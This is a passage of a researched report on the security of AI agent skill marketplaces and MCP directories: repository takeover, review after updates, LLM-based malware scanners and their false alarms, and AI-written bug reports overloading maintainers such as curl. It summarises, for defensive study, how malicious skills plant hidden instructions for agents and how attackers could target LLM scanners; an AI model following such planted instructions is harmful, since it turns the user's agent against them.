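GitHub protects popular projects by stopping people from reusing a repository's name once the repository has had enough downloads. To find out what this left exposed, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned account names and typed in the old repository names, without creating the repositories, to see whether GitHub would allow them. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 listed skills pointed to them. The researchers warned the marketplaces and kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

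The 121 exposed skills were only about 0.1% of those listed on the two sites. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's version of a "like". Half of the exposed skills on Skills.sh had 25 downloads or fewer, although one had 2,032.

More reviewers would hardly help here, because the attacker replaces the skill after any review, and the original may have been harmless. ClawHub largely avoids the problem by keeping its own copy of each skill and sending users that copy. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that the other marketplaces do the same.

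### After an update

Whoever supplies the tool to users controls what they get after the review, and in most of these directories that is not the directory.

| Directory | Check before listing | Who supplies the tool |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Ownership of the name | A package registry or the server's operator |
| Anthropic, Community | Automatic scan | The developer |
| Anthropic, Verified | Automatic scan, then a human test of each tool | The developer |
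| OpenAI | Review of each submission | The developer |
| ClawHub | Automatic scan | ClawHub |
| SkillsDirectory | Moderation and automatic scan | The author's GitHub repository |
| Skills.sh | No submission review | The author's GitHub repository |

A review can go out of date quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* looked at servers in the MCP Registry that had changed their description, packages or address between versions. The median server in this group made its first change on the day it appeared in the registry. Many of these early changes are probably publishers correcting their own entries, but a directory that reviewed the first version of such a server would still have approved an entry that changed the same day.

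Frequent changes may also be a warning sign. Servers that had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Careless development may cause both the changes and the weaknesses, according to the study. A directory can see such changes in the Registry's public data without reading any code, so it can easily use them to choose which servers to examine first.

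*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the Registry's descriptions for 89 days and found that a server's past changes are not enough to decide which approvals to renew, because re-checking servers according to how much they had changed misses too many later changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the reviewer saw, so that any edit cancels the approval, and also re-checking the whole list periodically.

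A directory could extend this to tools by connecting to each server, recording its list of tools and checking it for changes every day. That would catch a new tool or a rewritten description, but not a change made only in the code, like the one in postmark-mcp. For a remote server, the directory would need some proof of which code was running. *Same Name, Different Server* proposes a simpler way to protect users, by treating a move to a different host as a new product and asking for their consent again.

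### Version pinning

Users of a local server can protect themselves from unwanted changes by pinning its version. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,200 entries from configuration files in which software projects declare the MCP servers they use. The entries include the commands that start each server, so they could show how often people pin versions, but the paper gives no rate and leaves the question to future research.

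*Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined the configuration of AI coding agents and found 1,063 setups that used MCP. Of these, 260 (24.5%) started at least one server from a package without naming a version. The other three quarters did not necessarily pin versions, because some may have used only remote servers, which have no package to pin.

Pinning the server's version also does not pin the versions of its dependencies. In the March attack, naming an exact version of FutureSearch's tool would have kept out the malicious litellm release only if the tool itself had pinned its version of litellm.

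### Who maintains the servers

If directories leave vulnerable servers listed, users depend on the maintainers to fix them. Most publishers are small. The *MCP Registry Census* counted 15,709 in late August, of which 14,063 (90%) had a single server. Some of these are companies with one product, but many are probably individuals.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how maintainers respond to vulnerability reports. Working alone, Padilla searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran automated attacks against 414 of them. He checked the results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers over about ten weeks. In one case, a search tool passed the user's text straight into a database query, so an outsider could have read records they weren't supposed to see.

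Most of the people Padilla wrote to were individual developers, and many had published no security contact. Some fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and a few had abandoned the project while the server was still running. These are his first impressions, because 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential and he had not yet published response times. He tested only servers that required no login, so his findings may not hold for servers run by more careful operators.

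Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Only nine of the 41 he had rated critical were unreachable, so the most dangerous servers tended to stay up longer. An unreachable server hasn't necessarily been fixed, since the same code may return at another address.

Better-known projects can also be slow to fix vulnerabilities. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* covers 53 vulnerabilities, drawn from a national database and popular GitHub projects, and describes the response to them as generally slow and inadequate. The most common kind, in which a tool passes untrusted input to a sensitive operation, took substantial code changes and a long time to fix. Some fixes are incomplete. One server that converts web pages to text fetched any address it was given, including private pages on the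 operator's own network. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user then pointed out that attackers could get around it.

Even with more people to find flaws, reporting them would take a long time. *Same Name, Different Server* estimates that roughly 1,090 servers have a serious weakness. At Padilla's pace of 68 flaws in ten weeks, one researcher would need about three years to report a single flaw in each. That pace includes finding and confirming each flaw as well as writing to the maintainer, and AI could speed up much of this work. The maintainers would still have to read the reports and write the fixes.

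### Speed, openness and depth

A directory with a fixed number of reviewers can't be fast, open to everyone and thorough at the same time. Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on reviews, and the directory receives 740 new servers a day, the MCP Registry's rate in early November. That gives them 60 hours a day in total, or just under five minutes per server. If they spend an hour on each server instead, they can examine 60 a day, or 8% of what arrives.

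The directory can queue the other 92%, turn them away, or list them without human review. If it queues them, the backlog grows by 680 servers a day. The MCP Registry lists almost everything but doesn't review it in depth. OpenAI reviews everything, so developers have to wait. Anthropic lists connectors quickly and reserves human review for some of them. This seems the most sensible use of scarce reviewers, provided that users understand the labels and Anthropic chooses the right connectors to test.

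The choice of which repositories to review makes a big difference. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) traced how developers copy skills between GitHub repositories, using a record of about 2.2 million copies and other adoptions. A few repositories were the source of almost all the copying. Seddik built a model of which repositories others copy from and used it to choose 100 for review. Reviewing those 100 would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars.

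The same number of reviews would therefore have done about 30 times as much good, assuming that the reviewers recognised every high-risk skill and that developers then stopped copying it. Even so, about 85% of the high-risk adoptions would have gone ahead. *Same Name, Different Server* also found that stars are a poor guide to which MCP servers have weaknesses. Anthropic's rule of choosing connectors that are useful to many people is better than counting stars, because a harmful connector does more damage the more people use it. But the rule will tend to miss a new connector built to target a few valuable victims.

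A thorough review protects only the people who use the directory. Claude users can bypass Anthropic's directory by typing in a connector's address, and the longer a directory takes to review a connector, the more reason its developers have to hand out the address. When users bypass the directory, their application may be the last place where a person can stop a harmful action. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications had a step that made the agent wait for approval before running a tool.

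## Using AI to scan packages and agent skills

Software can examine every package or skill that a directory receives, which human reviewers cannot, but somebody still has to decide which alerts are right. The scanners in this section look for code or instructions meant to do harm, not for honest mistakes like the login flaw in litellm.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Many scanners apply fixed rules. They search files for patterns common in malware, such as code that reads saved passwords, and give the same answer every time they scan the same files. They are also fast. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 2.55 seconds a package for the rule-based scanner GuardDog. But these scanners have difficulty telling harmful programs from harmless ones, because both use the same functions. For example, a backup tool and a program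 that steals data both read private files and send them to another computer.

Fixed rules also work poorly on prose, which matters for skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious. They found 84% of the harmful elements in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. A language model can check whether such instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

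Pandey and colleagues built a scanner that gives a language model every file in a skill, along with written criteria. The model lists what it finds, and the scanner turns the findings into a threat score. It labels a skill suspicious if the score is at least 0.5 and malicious if it is at least 0.7. Lower thresholds would catch more malware and raise more false alarms. The scores also vary from run to run. When they scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict, and most of the verdicts that changed were for skills with scores close to a threshold.

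*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to list the capabilities described in a skill's documentation and another to list what its code does, then looks for mismatches. More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills tested failed this strict audit. *SkillProbe* also notes that the auditing agents have to read untrusted material, so an attacker may target the scanner itself.

A scanner can also run the item in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that records which programs start and which servers they contact. Pandey and colleagues did this for nearly all the skills they studied, and a model from a different company judged most of the recordings. A sandbox records only what a skill does during that run, so it can miss other behavior. Reading the files raised threat alerts for 303 skills and running them in the sandbox raised alerts for 44, but only 11 skills raised alerts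 both ways.

A scanner's alert may go to a registry's staff, as on npm, or to the user, as on ClawHub. Pandey and colleagues let their system raise the severity of a verdict automatically, but a person has to approve any decision to lower it, because wrongly clearing a skill could hide an attack.

### Rare malware and false alarms

Most skills are harmless, so even a scanner that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. We need to know how common malicious skills are to work out how many alarms would be false.

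Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues in January 2026. They used fixed patterns and a language model to pick out 4,287 of them and ran these in sandboxes stocked with fake passwords, where 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The catalogues removed all 157.

The true share is probably higher. The researchers did not examine the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, but they re-checked 413 candidates that the sandbox stage had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93% contained code that never ran during the test, and they do not report how much of it was harmful. The share could also change quickly, because one attacker had published 54% of the confirmed malicious skills.

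Now take the 238,180 unique skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected, and suppose that 0.16% of them, or 381, are malicious. A scanner that catches 95% of these finds 362. If its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 5%, it also flags 11,890 harmless skills. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, is then:

362 ÷ (362 + 11,890) ≈ 3%

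Checking the alerts at ten minutes each would take one reviewer about 2,040 hours, or 340 six-hour days. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the scanner would flag only 238 harmless skills, precision would rise to 60%, and checking would take 100 hours.

| Method | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every skill | up to 381 | – | – | 39,700 |
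| Scanner catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 362 | 11,890 | 3% | 2,040 |
| Scanner catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 362 | 238 | 60% | 100 |
| Scanner catches 43%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 162 | 238 | 41% | 67 |

Even the scanner with 3% precision saves 95% of the work of reading everything. But no large marketplace reads everything, and for one that reads nothing today, 2,040 hours of checking is new work. It may decide to pass the alerts to users instead.

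With *b* as the share of items that are malicious, *r* as the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* as its false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Precision reaches one half when *f* is about equal to *br*, which here is 0.15%. Precision is higher if malware is more common. Pandey and colleagues' scanner classified 206 of 6,309 skills as malicious, or 3.3%, and at that rate the scanner with 5% false positives would have a precision of 39%. The 3.3% figure may be too high to use here, since it comes from a scanner's classifications and the largest group of threats was hacking tools that people had published as skills.

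Reviewers may also need less than ten minutes per alert. In a study by Guo and colleagues, three experts checked 7,787 npm packages from malware collections in about 287 hours of work, or roughly two minutes per package. They could work this fast because scanners had shown them which lines to read. At that speed, the 12,252 alerts in the example would take about 450 hours. The experts did not confirm 1,367 of the packages, about one in six, as malware.

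### What PyPI's administrators would accept

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022; retitled *Bad Snakes* in 2023), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed people who had worked with the scanner. PyPI's administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. The tools that the researchers tested had false-positive rates between 15% and 97%.

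Academic researchers often try to catch as much malware as possible and accept some false alarms. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories*, a summary by the three authors' employer, argues that for a registry, avoiding false alarms matters more. Newman told Dark Reading that PyPI had 20,000 releases a week, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 200 alerts. He thought a useful scanner would need a rate of around 0.01%, even if it missed some malware. That would be two false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, they would take up the 20 minutes a week that the administrators said they could spare.

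These limits are probably somewhat out of date. PyPI now has a full-time safety engineer, who can spend more than 20 minutes a week on alerts. But it received 3.9 million files in 2025, or 75,000 a week, and a scanner with a 0.01% false positive rate would wrongly flag seven or eight files a week.

*One Detector Fits All* shows that a detector with a low false-positive rate can miss most malicious packages. Tuned to a rate of 0.1%, its detector caught 92 malicious PyPI packages, 43% of those in the test, and raised 81 false alarms. The paper estimates that reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, within the administrators' time budget. If the same rates applied to skills, reviewers would have much less to check, but 219 malicious skills would get through (last row of the table above).

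Vu and colleagues also found that PyPI's reliance on outside researchers worked, because those researchers deal with most of the false alarms before an administrator sees anything.

### Detectors in benchmark tests

Scanners can look much more precise in published tests than they would be on a registry. Guo and colleagues compared 11 npm detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. IntelGuard, which gives a language model examples of known malware to compare with the code, performed best overall. It caught 94% of the malware with 108 false alarms, so 98% of what it flagged was malicious (its precision).

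But nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious. The 108 false alarms are 1.5% of the harmless packages. If only 0.16% of a collection were malicious, a detector with that false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 9%. The last column of the next table applies the same adjustment to other detectors and to two combinations.

| Detector | Malware caught | Precision in the test | Precision if 0.16% is malicious |
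|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 94% | 98% | 9% |
| GuardDog | 90% | 97% | 6% |
| SAP (decision tree) | 66% | 99.9% | 60% |
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector flags it | 97% | 97% | 5% |
| IntelGuard and GuardDog both flag it | 86% | 99% | 26% |

Real precision may be higher than the last column shows, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms than others. The order of the rows should still hold, and it differs from the paper's ranking. Guo and colleagues recommend flagging a package when either IntelGuard or MalPacDetector does, a rule that gave the best overall score in their test. On the 238,180 skills, adding MalPacDetector to IntelGuard in this way would find about 13 more malicious skills and raise about 3,200 more false alarms. A registry with few reviewers would do better to require two detectors to agree.

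Detectors also tend to miss the same malware. IntelGuard missed 6% of the malware, and this version of MalPacDetector missed 26%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1.6% of the malware would have evaded both, but 2.8% did.

How a scanner uses a language model can matter as much as which model it uses. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, used the same model as IntelGuard but caught only 44% of the malware. It prompts the model to judge the code without examples and then to critique its own conclusions. During that critique, the model often changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

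*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on PyPI malware with different prompts and settings. The models caught less than half of the malware in only 1.6% of the combinations. False alarms were the main problem, because in about half of the combinations most of the packages the models flagged were harmless. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The paper recommends using language models to pick out packages for people to review.

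GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was close to perfect in this test, and newer models may well do better. But the test had only 93 harmless files, all short. A model that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing the model on about 3,000 harmless files and getting no false positives.

### What marketplace alerts refer to

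In March 2026, SkillsDirectory flagged 6% of its skills, Skills.sh 23% and ClawHub 46.8%, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Differences in how much malware the three directories hold could explain some of this variation, but scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, and all five flagged 33.

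The researchers then checked whether flagged skills made sense as part of the projects they came from. A skill that reads login details looks alarming by itself but may be normal in a project for managing cloud servers. They drew a random sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged, which gave 2,887 pairs of a skill and a repository. After a language model read extracts from each project's documentation and code, only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

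The 0.52% is a share of those flagged combinations, not of all skills, so it doesn't measure how common malicious skills are. The other 2,872 combinations may not all be safe, because the model was given at most 100 lines from each of three project files, and an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a harmful skill. Two researchers checked a random sample of 18 repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of the repositories could be harmful.

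Looking at a skill's GitHub project is still a good way to decide which alerts to check first, and it costs less than one cent per skill. It would not have helped with ClawHub's alerts, though, because ClawHub's skills are not linked to a GitHub project. The researchers left ClawHub out for that reason.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the alerts from three scanners on 67,453 versions of ClawHub skills. The first scanner, VirusTotal, collects the verdicts of about seventy antivirus programs. The second applies fixed rules. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to look for risky powers and for behaviour that the skill's description doesn't mention. More than half of the versions (35,600) received an alert from at least one scanner. Of those, 82% received an alert from only one scanner, and only 468 were flagged by all three.

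The scanners flag different skills largely because they look for different things. ClawHub uses another language model to reach a final verdict from their alerts and other information, such as where a skill came from. It judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 7%, but SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the suspicious ones. For 50 of the 206 malicious skills, no scanner had raised an alert. A marketplace that acted only when all three scanners agreed would therefore miss most of the skills that ClawHub considers malicious.

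Koc and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, because no person had confirmed the final verdicts. They work for the foundation behind OpenClaw or for NVIDIA. Their examples still show why counting false alarms can mislead. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, and ClawHub marked it suspicious. The skill does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose. It isn't malware, but the alert was useful because the maintainer could correct the description and restrict who can send commands.

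ClawHub would need about 4,250 hours to review every suspicious skill for ten minutes each. It could save some of that time by separating alerts that a skill may be malicious from alerts about what a skill can access. A reviewer has to investigate a skill that may steal passwords, but ClawHub could automatically message an author to ask why a skill needs certain access.

### Looking for missed threats

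Checking a scanner's alerts can reveal false alarms but not missed malware, so researchers also have to read a sample of the skills it didn't flag. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 that their scanner had rated benign. Reviewers read every file in them and found no missed threats.

If a share *m* of the benign-rated skills were malicious, the chance of finding none in a sample of 140 would be (1 − *m*)¹⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.1%. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that no more than about 2.1% of the benign-rated skills are malicious, provided that the reviewers recognised every threat they read.

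This result is weaker than it may seem. 2.1% of the 5,971 benign-rated skills would be about 125 missed threats. The scanner flagged 338 skills as suspicious or malicious, so even if all of those alerts were right, it could have missed more than a quarter of all the threats. If only 0.16% of skills are malicious, a scanner that never flagged anything would pass the same test 80% of the time, because a random sample of 140 would usually contain no malware.

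A larger sample would help, but lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reading 3,000 skills, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Planting known malicious skills among the others would take less time, although the planted skills may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Pandey and colleagues tested a scanner they had built themselves. They do not report its precision because they had not finished checking its alerts.

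### Cheap scans and changing attacks

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its scanner uses a small language model to find the five passages in a skill that most strongly attract the model's attention as instructions, and a larger model then judges only those passages. Scanning 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost about $34. The researchers set the threshold high enough that the scanner raised no false alarms on their calibration data, because the limiting factor was the time people had to check alerts.

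Two of the authors then examined 359 flagged skills, some of which came only from a comparison scan that gave the larger model the full text. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be hacking or security tools, and 27 to be false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes the security tools and the disputed cases. The two authors confirmed 36% of all 359 flagged skills as malicious.

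Even if all 121 disputed skills were harmless, false alarms would be about 0.11% of the skills scanned. A false-positive rate near 0.1% is therefore possible on real marketplaces, and checking 359 alerts at ten minutes each would take only about 60 hours. Like the PyPI detector, the scanner keeps false alarms low but misses malware, catching about half of 21 planted attacks in a laboratory test. Etteib and colleagues also wrote that it does not target harmful code in separate script files, so a marketplace would need another scanner for those.

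At this price, a marketplace could rescan everything whenever a better model comes out, which human reviewers could not do. It could also pay for a second, more expensive review of the flagged skills. Better models may also settle some of the disputed cases, but probably not all, because two people who had read the full skill could not agree on them.

Scanners also have to keep up with changes in malware. Guo and colleagues found that the SAP detector caught 87% of npm malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. The malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code, so the patterns the detector had learned from older examples worked less well. SAP had 60% precision in the table above, so a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that a scanner will stay useful. IntelGuard caught more than 91% of the malware in every period from 2021 on, perhaps because it compares what code does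 rather than how it looks.

About 80% of the malware in the npm comparison used no techniques to avoid detection. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication, which gave attackers little reason to use them. Now that npm has announced such scanning, attackers have more reason to hide their code, so tests on older malware probably overstate how much scanners will catch in future.

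## What AI-written bug reports and patches do to maintainers' workload

AI models can search software for accidental flaws as well as malicious code. Many outsiders now use them to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and send the results to the maintainers. A model can write a long bug report, or a *patch* to fix the bug, in minutes. Someone with authority over the project must then check whether the report is right and the patch is safe to accept.

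A rough formula for the maintainers' work is:

hours a week = reports a week × (hours to judge a report + share that are real × hours to repair a flaw)

Cheap AI increases the number of bug reports, and as the AI gets better, a larger share of them describe real bugs. Maintainers can therefore end up with more work because the reports have improved.

### How curl's problem changed

curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and many other devices contain it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, often writes about the security reports it receives.

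curl used to pay for reports of real vulnerabilities, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, describe how AI-written reports reduced the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Many described flaws that didn't exist, and the curl team had to investigate them anyway. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

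By April, curl was again confirming about 16% of reports as vulnerabilities (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Copilot or Culprit?*). Ending the payments may have helped by removing a reason to invent flaws. Better models were probably the larger cause, because the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman noticed a similar improvement in March.

Reports kept arriving after payments for them stopped. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) reported one every 20 hours in mid-April. In May, *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se) gave the rate as four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate.

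Suppose a report takes one hour to judge and a vulnerability takes eight hours to repair. In 2025, when the team received about four reports a week and 5% were real, this work would have taken about six hours a week. In April 2026, with 8.4 reports a week and 16% real, it would have taken 19 hours, over half of them spent on repairs. The workload would have more than tripled while the number of reports roughly doubled, because a larger share of the reports needed repairs.

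Besides changing the code to repair a vulnerability, Stenberg has to find out when the flaw entered curl, write a public advisory and discuss everything with the reporter and the rest of the team. The formula also leaves out reports that turn out to describe ordinary bugs, which the team still has to fix. These reports made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl release due on 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The previous release had fixed nine. One of the 22 was so serious that the team moved the release forward.

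Among other attempts to reduce the load, the team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing other people's contributions. When they resumed taking reports in August, they knew of no harm from the pause, though attackers may have found flaws in the meantime.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. In daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how severe it is. Outsiders can also help write the fixes. But attackers can read about a flaw before users have a repaired version. curl accepts this risk only for minor flaws, but more than 90% of past submissions quickly turned out to be below the "high" severity level.

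Even refusing a report can take a long time. One reporter appealed against curl's decision not to register a bug as a vulnerability. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with curl.

### Forty-five claims in one email

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* lists the team's verdicts:

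| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 91% of cases but a vulnerability in only 11%. The 11% isn't directly comparable with April's 16%, because curl had since raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Many of the bugs occur only with combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

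Several reports included patches. A few were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so a maintainer who accepted patches without understanding them would have made curl less safe.

Stenberg wrote about the email within about a month of receiving it, and by then the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is fast, but curl has several experienced maintainers, some of whom work on it full time.

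### Reports in 101 projects

Liu and colleagues examined whether other projects had similar experiences. They collected 120,918 public bug reports from the Linux kernel and 100 randomly chosen popular projects, covering January 2024 to September 2026. Two language models labelled the reports, and three people settled the cases where the labels differed.

The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since reporters don't always admit to using AI. But the total number of reports stayed about the same. Most of the AI-involved reports came from people who had run into a problem and then used AI to investigate or describe it. Many of them would presumably have reported it anyway. So the flood of reports at curl may be typical of security reports, which projects often handle privately,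 rather than of bug reports in general.

Reports of bugs that an AI system found by itself are still uncommon, but they rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

AI-involved reports have also become more reliable. Among those that maintainers had judged, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects. However, the share of reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers judge the most convincing reports first, that may explain some of the apparent improvement.

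Fewer than one in five reports of AI-discovered bugs received any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Maintainers have less reason to investigate a bug that no user has run into. But an unanswered report may still describe a real flaw, so a small workload does not mean that a project is keeping up with its bug reports.

When reporters used AI to reproduce the problem, the odds that maintainers would confirm the bug were 2.25 times as high. For a report that otherwise had an even chance of being confirmed, this would mean a chance of about 69%. Using AI to write the report had no clear effect.

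Maintainers nevertheless rejected eight of 34 AI-generated *reproducers* (23.53%), the code or instructions that are supposed to trigger a bug, compared with 5.14% of others. The two findings are compatible, because a reproducer is strong evidence if it works but wastes the maintainer's time if it doesn't. The sample of AI-generated reproducers is small, so their rejection rate could easily change with more data. Maintainers also used 17% of AI-written fixes, compared with 21% of other fixes.

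Liu's team then reported AI-discovered bugs more carefully. They reran every reproducer on the latest version of the software, had colleagues check the claims and stayed available for questions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports (70%), rejected two and had not decided on the rest. In the main dataset, maintainers had accepted only 26% of AI-discovered reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair because all 53 bugs came from *fuzzing*, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Failures found this way tend to be ones that others can repeat. Still, the researchers did work that the maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

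Maintainers are starting to use AI themselves. AI was involved in 0.07% of their replies to bug reports in 2024 and 3.40% in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total. The most common uses were investigating code and recommending fixes.

This may eventually reduce the time it takes to judge a report, but there is little sign of that so far. AI-assisted reports of bugs that people had found each led to 0.46 more maintainer actions than comparable reports, on top of a usual average of about two. Some of the extra actions were requests for information, perhaps because maintainers had to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed. At curl, AI reviewers regularly catch mistakes in proposed changes, but people still review the changes.

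### Proposed changes from strangers

On GitHub, people who can't change a project's code directly can propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer accepts (merges) or rejects. Afroz and colleagues analysed pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects between 2023 and 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the first two years, projected what 2025 would have looked like if earlier trends had continued, and compared the projection with what happened.

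| Contributors | Extra pull requests a week | Change in merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring | 497 (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 (+5.8%) | −18.18% |
| All | 520 (+6.8%) | −1.1% |

The 18.18% drop is relative to the projection. In absolute terms, the merge rate for one-time contributors fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly 50%.

The study did not observe who used AI, so other changes in 2025 could explain part of the drop. The results also don't fit together well, because the overall merge rate fell by less than the rate in either group even though the mix of the two groups hardly changed. The researchers modelled each row separately, and the effect sizes are probably less certain than the decimals suggest.

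Newcomers accounted for very little of the extra volume. Their 25 additional pull requests a week, spread over 294 projects, come to about one per project every 12 weeks. A typical project in this sample would therefore save little work by excluding newcomers, although a few projects receive far more of these pull requests than average.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI output, or something similar. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, and the monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026. The burden was uneven, with two projects receiving 42% of these pull requests. The count leaves out projects that use other words or no label.

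Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests, which is unsurprising given the label. The study's more useful finding is that the median time to rejection was about six hours and the median pull request received one comment. Only 13.9% of the contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Some of the rejected contributors may have been honest beginners.

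### Where future maintainers come from

Maintainers usually start as outsiders. They fix something small, come back with more, and after months or years the project trusts them to review other people's work. So when a project rejects a newcomer, it may also lose a future maintainer.

A hypothetical team of ten maintainers stays the same size if a fifth leave each year and two newcomers replace them. If stricter rules cut the replacements to one a year, the team shrinks to nine after one year and to between seven and eight after three, and eventually settles at five. The rules make review easier immediately, but the loss of reviewers takes years to show.

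Afroz and colleagues call this a rigidity trap. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close submissions without review if they had obvious warning signs. Only 34% were likely to make the greater effort of spreading the work by rotating reviewers or inviting the community to help.

The size of the long-term loss is unknown. If most of the rejected people only wanted a line on their CV and would never have returned, the supply of maintainers may hardly change. At curl, 29 of the 43 people whose code went into the September release were new contributors, so a project under heavy pressure can still admit newcomers. But with fewer newcomers, a project is more likely to have only one volunteer who seems ready to take over, and the xz-utils case showed how dangerous that is.

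### Rules for AI contributions

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, compared 67 projects and communities that had written rules on AI contributions by February 2026. Fourteen mainly prohibit AI contributions, 40 allow them under special conditions, and 13 apply the same quality rules to everyone. These numbers don't show how common each approach is in open source, because the researchers looked for projects with explicit rules.

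Some projects ban AI-generated code mainly for legal reasons. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, refuses it because the code's copyright status is unsettled. More reviewers would not resolve that concern, since they can't tell by reading whether a model has reproduced somebody else's code.

Among the projects that set conditions, llama.cpp requires contributors to disclose all AI use. Disclosure helps a maintainer decide how closely to look, but few of the pull requests labelled as slop disclosed AI use, which suggests that many people ignore such rules. Kornia, an image-processing library, asks contributors to paste in the results of tests they have run on their own machines. A contributor could fake these results, but they are easier to check than a disclosure because a maintainer can rerun the tests.

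curl belongs to the third group and holds contributors to the same standards whether or not they use AI. The popular command-line tool Oh My Zsh takes a similar approach and gives a short reason for its rules: "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation."

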